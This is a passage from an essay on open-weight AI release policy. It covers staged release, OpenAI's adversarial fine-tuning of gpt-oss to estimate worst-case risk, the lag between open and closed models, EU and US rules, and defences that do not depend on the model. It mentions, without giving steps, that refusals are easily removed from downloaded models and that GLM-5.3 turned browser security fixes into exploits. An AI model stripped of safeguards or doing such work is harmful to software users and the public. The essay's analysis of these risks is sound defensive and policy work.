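Neither condition holds for the owners of a downloaded AI model. Publishing a new way to remove its refusals helps anyone who wants to remove them, and it can't repair the copies people already have. Outside testing is still valuable because it can stop developers and governments from relying on a weak safeguard in the next model. The retests of TAR, for example, showed that attacks succeeded far more often than the first results suggested. Testers can report that a safeguard failed, and how much time and money the attack took, without publishing the steps.

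## What developers and governments can do before and after releasing a model

Outside testing can improve the next model, but a developer can't recall weights it has already published. The developer therefore has to act before release, when nobody knows how people will use the model.

### Ways to release a model

The developer can withhold the weights and offer the model only through its own servers. This keeps the filters, monitoring and account checks that a download removes, but customers depend on the company and can't freely examine or adapt the model.

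A developer can also release the model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, in February and the largest in November, after looking for misuse of the smaller ones. Developers now more often host a model first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A few weeks of hosted use can show how people use the model with its filters on, but not what an altered copy could do. The delay helps only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights. With the earlier Kimi K3, Moonshot announced in advance when the weights would come out, so it probably didn't plan to use the hosted period to decide whether to release them.

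Developers can also publish a version of the model without certain knowledge and keep the full version on a server for vetted users. Filtering has worked better for facts about biology than for hacking skills.

Finally, the developer can publish the full model and rely on defences elsewhere, such as DNA suppliers checking the orders they receive. This costs the developer the least, because others run and pay for those defences.

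*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects to treating models as simply open or closed. A developer can mix the two, for example by publishing a small model and hosting a large one.

### Testing the model an owner could make

Developers have often reported how frequently an open-weight model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this refusal rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. Their team at OpenAI therefore altered gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company released in August 2025, and tested the altered versions before the release.

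The team simulated an attacker with expertise in training AI models, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It removed the refusals from one private copy of the model and trained other copies to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The first copy refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities.

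OpenAI compared the altered copies with a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse requests, to judge how dangerous the copies were in absolute terms. It had already rated o3 below "High" capability. In biology, a model rated High could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

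The comparison with three open-weight models already available (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) was meant to show what releasing gpt-oss would add. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, though often by a small margin. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded the altered model didn't reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered. OpenAI published the original model.

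This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, although OpenAI was largely evaluating its own model. The researchers didn't alter the rival models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. A more lasting problem is that the study used the training techniques of 2025, and owners can apply later techniques to the same weights. For its conclusion to last, a developer needs the altered model to be well below the danger level.

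No developer of a later leading open-weight model seems to have published a comparable study. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version, which shows how much ability the filtering removed but not how much a well-funded owner could restore. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking and biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

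Government testers do some of this work, but often after the weights are public. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI says it planned to test Kimi K3 once the weights came out. It also says its results probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't optimise the models for the tests.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with rival open-weight models is a test of *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other sources:

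marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The marginal risk of releasing a model can be negative. If a new model helps hospitals repair their software more than it helps criminals attack them, the release reduces total harm.

It makes sense to judge a model by what it adds to existing tools, because blocking information that everyone already has achieves little. The result depends on which tools are used for comparison, and the useful baseline is whatever the people we worry about can actually use. A model may add a lot to what a novice can do with a search engine but almost nothing to what they can do with the best existing open-weight model. Comparing it with a closed model is harder, because the closed model may be just as capable, but an attacker has to get past its filters without losing their account.

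The harm a release adds also depends on how soon a rival would release a similar model. If a release would add $10 million of harm a month, but a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, the developer can say that its release adds about $40 million of harm, because the same harm would occur without it from the fifth month on. But if several developers each expect a rival to release, they can all reason this way and together cause the harm that each assumed would happen anyway.

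Small increases can also add up. In another invented example, if each new model is 10 percent more dangerous than the best open-weight model before it, the danger after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. A developer can avoid this by also setting a fixed ceiling, as OpenAI did with its High level, and withholding any model that exceeds it, even if a rival has already published something similar.

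### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

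Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out. It grew to 93 days because 29 more days passed without a better open-weight model, so the measured lag depends partly on when someone measures it. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

For hacking, the lag seems somewhat longer. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the lag has broadly held since July.

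The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is.

| Analysis | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability on December 3, 2026 | About 3 months |
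| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so their technical lead could be longer. But defenders can prepare only with models they can access. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

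### Why people disagree about publishing weights

Open-weight models let people keep their data on their own machines and adapt a model to their work. Safety researchers can study the weights directly, as some AISI staff do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

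People who favour restriction can reply that neither project needs the newest and most capable model. This is a good argument about the cassava project, but a weaker one about a small security team defending a company against attackers who use the latest tools.

Supporters of openness also don't want to depend on a few companies, or on the governments that regulate them. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that they would turn to Chinese open-weight models if American ones disappeared. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models for the same reason. Users would then have an alternative to models with weak safeguards, but they could still alter the safer models.

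Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates that a developer able to recall a dangerous model can also cut off harmless customers, and that it is hard to have the first ability without the second. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

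The competition argument is partly about price. AISI calculated that one of its long hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models and $46 with GLM-5.2. Cheap models help attackers as well as defenders. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues that open-weight models discourage investment in better ones. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread.

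The best argument for restriction is that publishing weights is permanent, and open-weight models are now good enough for a mistaken release to matter. If a developer withholds weights by mistake, people lose some months of benefits, but the developer can reverse the decision at any time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 per release.

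The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks people have exaggerated the danger. In early October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of its Mythos model in April. Later in October, companies disclosed a wave of critical software flaws. Lambert says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stands by his view but is "nervous about it". He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that harm so far has mostly affected people who run large digital services.

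The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

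Lambert's argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology. Companies can repair software and restore data from backups, so society can recover from attacks and learn from them. If a developer wrongly decides to publish weights that help someone release a pathogen, people could die before anyone learns from the mistake. It therefore makes sense to ask for much stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model that is good at biology.

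### What the law asks of open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document how they built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish the weights under a genuinely open licence are exempt from the first two requirements.

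That exemption disappears for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. With 100 billion weights in use and 20 trillion tokens, *C* is about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice says that safety measures should take account of how the developer releases the model and withstand pressure such as fine-tuning. Few of the defences that researchers have tested could meet that standard for a downloaded model.

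People who modify a model usually have no duties under these rules. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone as the provider of a new model if their modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and their duties then cover only the modification. Removing a model's refusals takes minutes, so it uses far less compute than that. The rule protects small companies that fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and it would be hard to write one that burdened only people with harmful purposes. Other laws can still punish what someone does with a modified model.

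The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that make a model available in the EU, including by posting it on a public website. The Commission can fine them and order them to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

No general US federal law requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government's voluntary review of frontier models, which can last up to 30 days before release, covers only closed models. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The review therefore leaves out the models that most need testing before release, since companies can still correct closed models afterwards. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told AI companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models. Including them might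 help with American developers, but an industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says such a framework was never the right tool for Chinese ones.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes a little further and has no exemption for open weights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

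Some American officials have also suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which limits what American firms may supply to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government hadn't listed any open-weight developer over claims that Chinese companies had copied American models. Listing a company could make its next model harder to build but wouldn't affect files people already have. Uren also reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on open weights. Those could matter more, because China's government can stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

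Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans on open models but says their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. OpenAI's study shows that a developer can at least measure some of these risks before release, so requiring such tests seems reasonable for models near the frontier. The tests would be expensive for a university or a small company, which is a good reason not to require them for other models.

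### Defences that don't depend on the model

None of these rules can make a downloaded model refuse a request. Other defences work regardless of what the model outputs, because they block a later step towards harm or limit the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides these defences into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

Someone who learns how to make an explosive still needs the ingredients. EU law restricts sales of certain explosive ingredients to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Screening DNA orders applies the same principle to pathogens. These checks also catch people who got their instructions from a book rather than a model. But a buyer needs only one careless supplier. Hacking has no equivalent check because it requires only a computer.

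The main defence against hacking is to find and fix software flaws before attackers do. AI can help with this, and The Next Web reports that Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. But a fix does nothing until people install it, and Lee's Firefox tests show that attackers can use that delay. Software companies can shorten it by sending out security fixes as soon as they publish the underlying code, and by installing them automatically. This is much harder for hospital equipment that nobody can switch off, or for old devices whose maker no longer exists.

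Public-health preparation protects people against a pathogen whether it comes from nature, an accident or an attack. Britain authorised a Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to reduce this to 100 days. Even that would be too slow on its own, because cases that double every week increase about 20,000-fold in 100 days. Governments would also need to detect outbreaks early, for example by testing sewage, and to stockpile good masks and improve ventilation in buildings.

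Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this kind of resilience should become central to managing AI risks, and call it the "most neglected component today". They see training models to behave well as only one part of a broad set of defences. They also doubt that limiting access will be enough, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The history of bypasses supports both points, though developers could still give defenders time by delaying the release of the most dangerous models.

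The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar case for resilience as an alternative to restricting what companies may release. It also raises the question of why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. One likely reason is that they must pay for masks and ventilation now but get no credit for the epidemics these prevent.

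The biggest problem for this approach is that organisations may be slow to build defences if, as Kapoor and colleagues argue in the same essay, AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can change. Open-weight models currently reach the abilities of closed ones within months, while a hospital may take years to replace its computers. Many attackers will also be slow to use new tools, but defenders have to prepare for the quickest of them.

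Governments could make better use of the months before open-weight models match the best closed ones. They could give hospitals, software companies and vaccine researchers early access to the closed models, then check whether the most important fixes are finished before the open-weight models arrive. Where the fixes are unlikely to be ready in time, as with a dangerous new ability in biology, there is a strong case for asking developers to delay releasing the weights.
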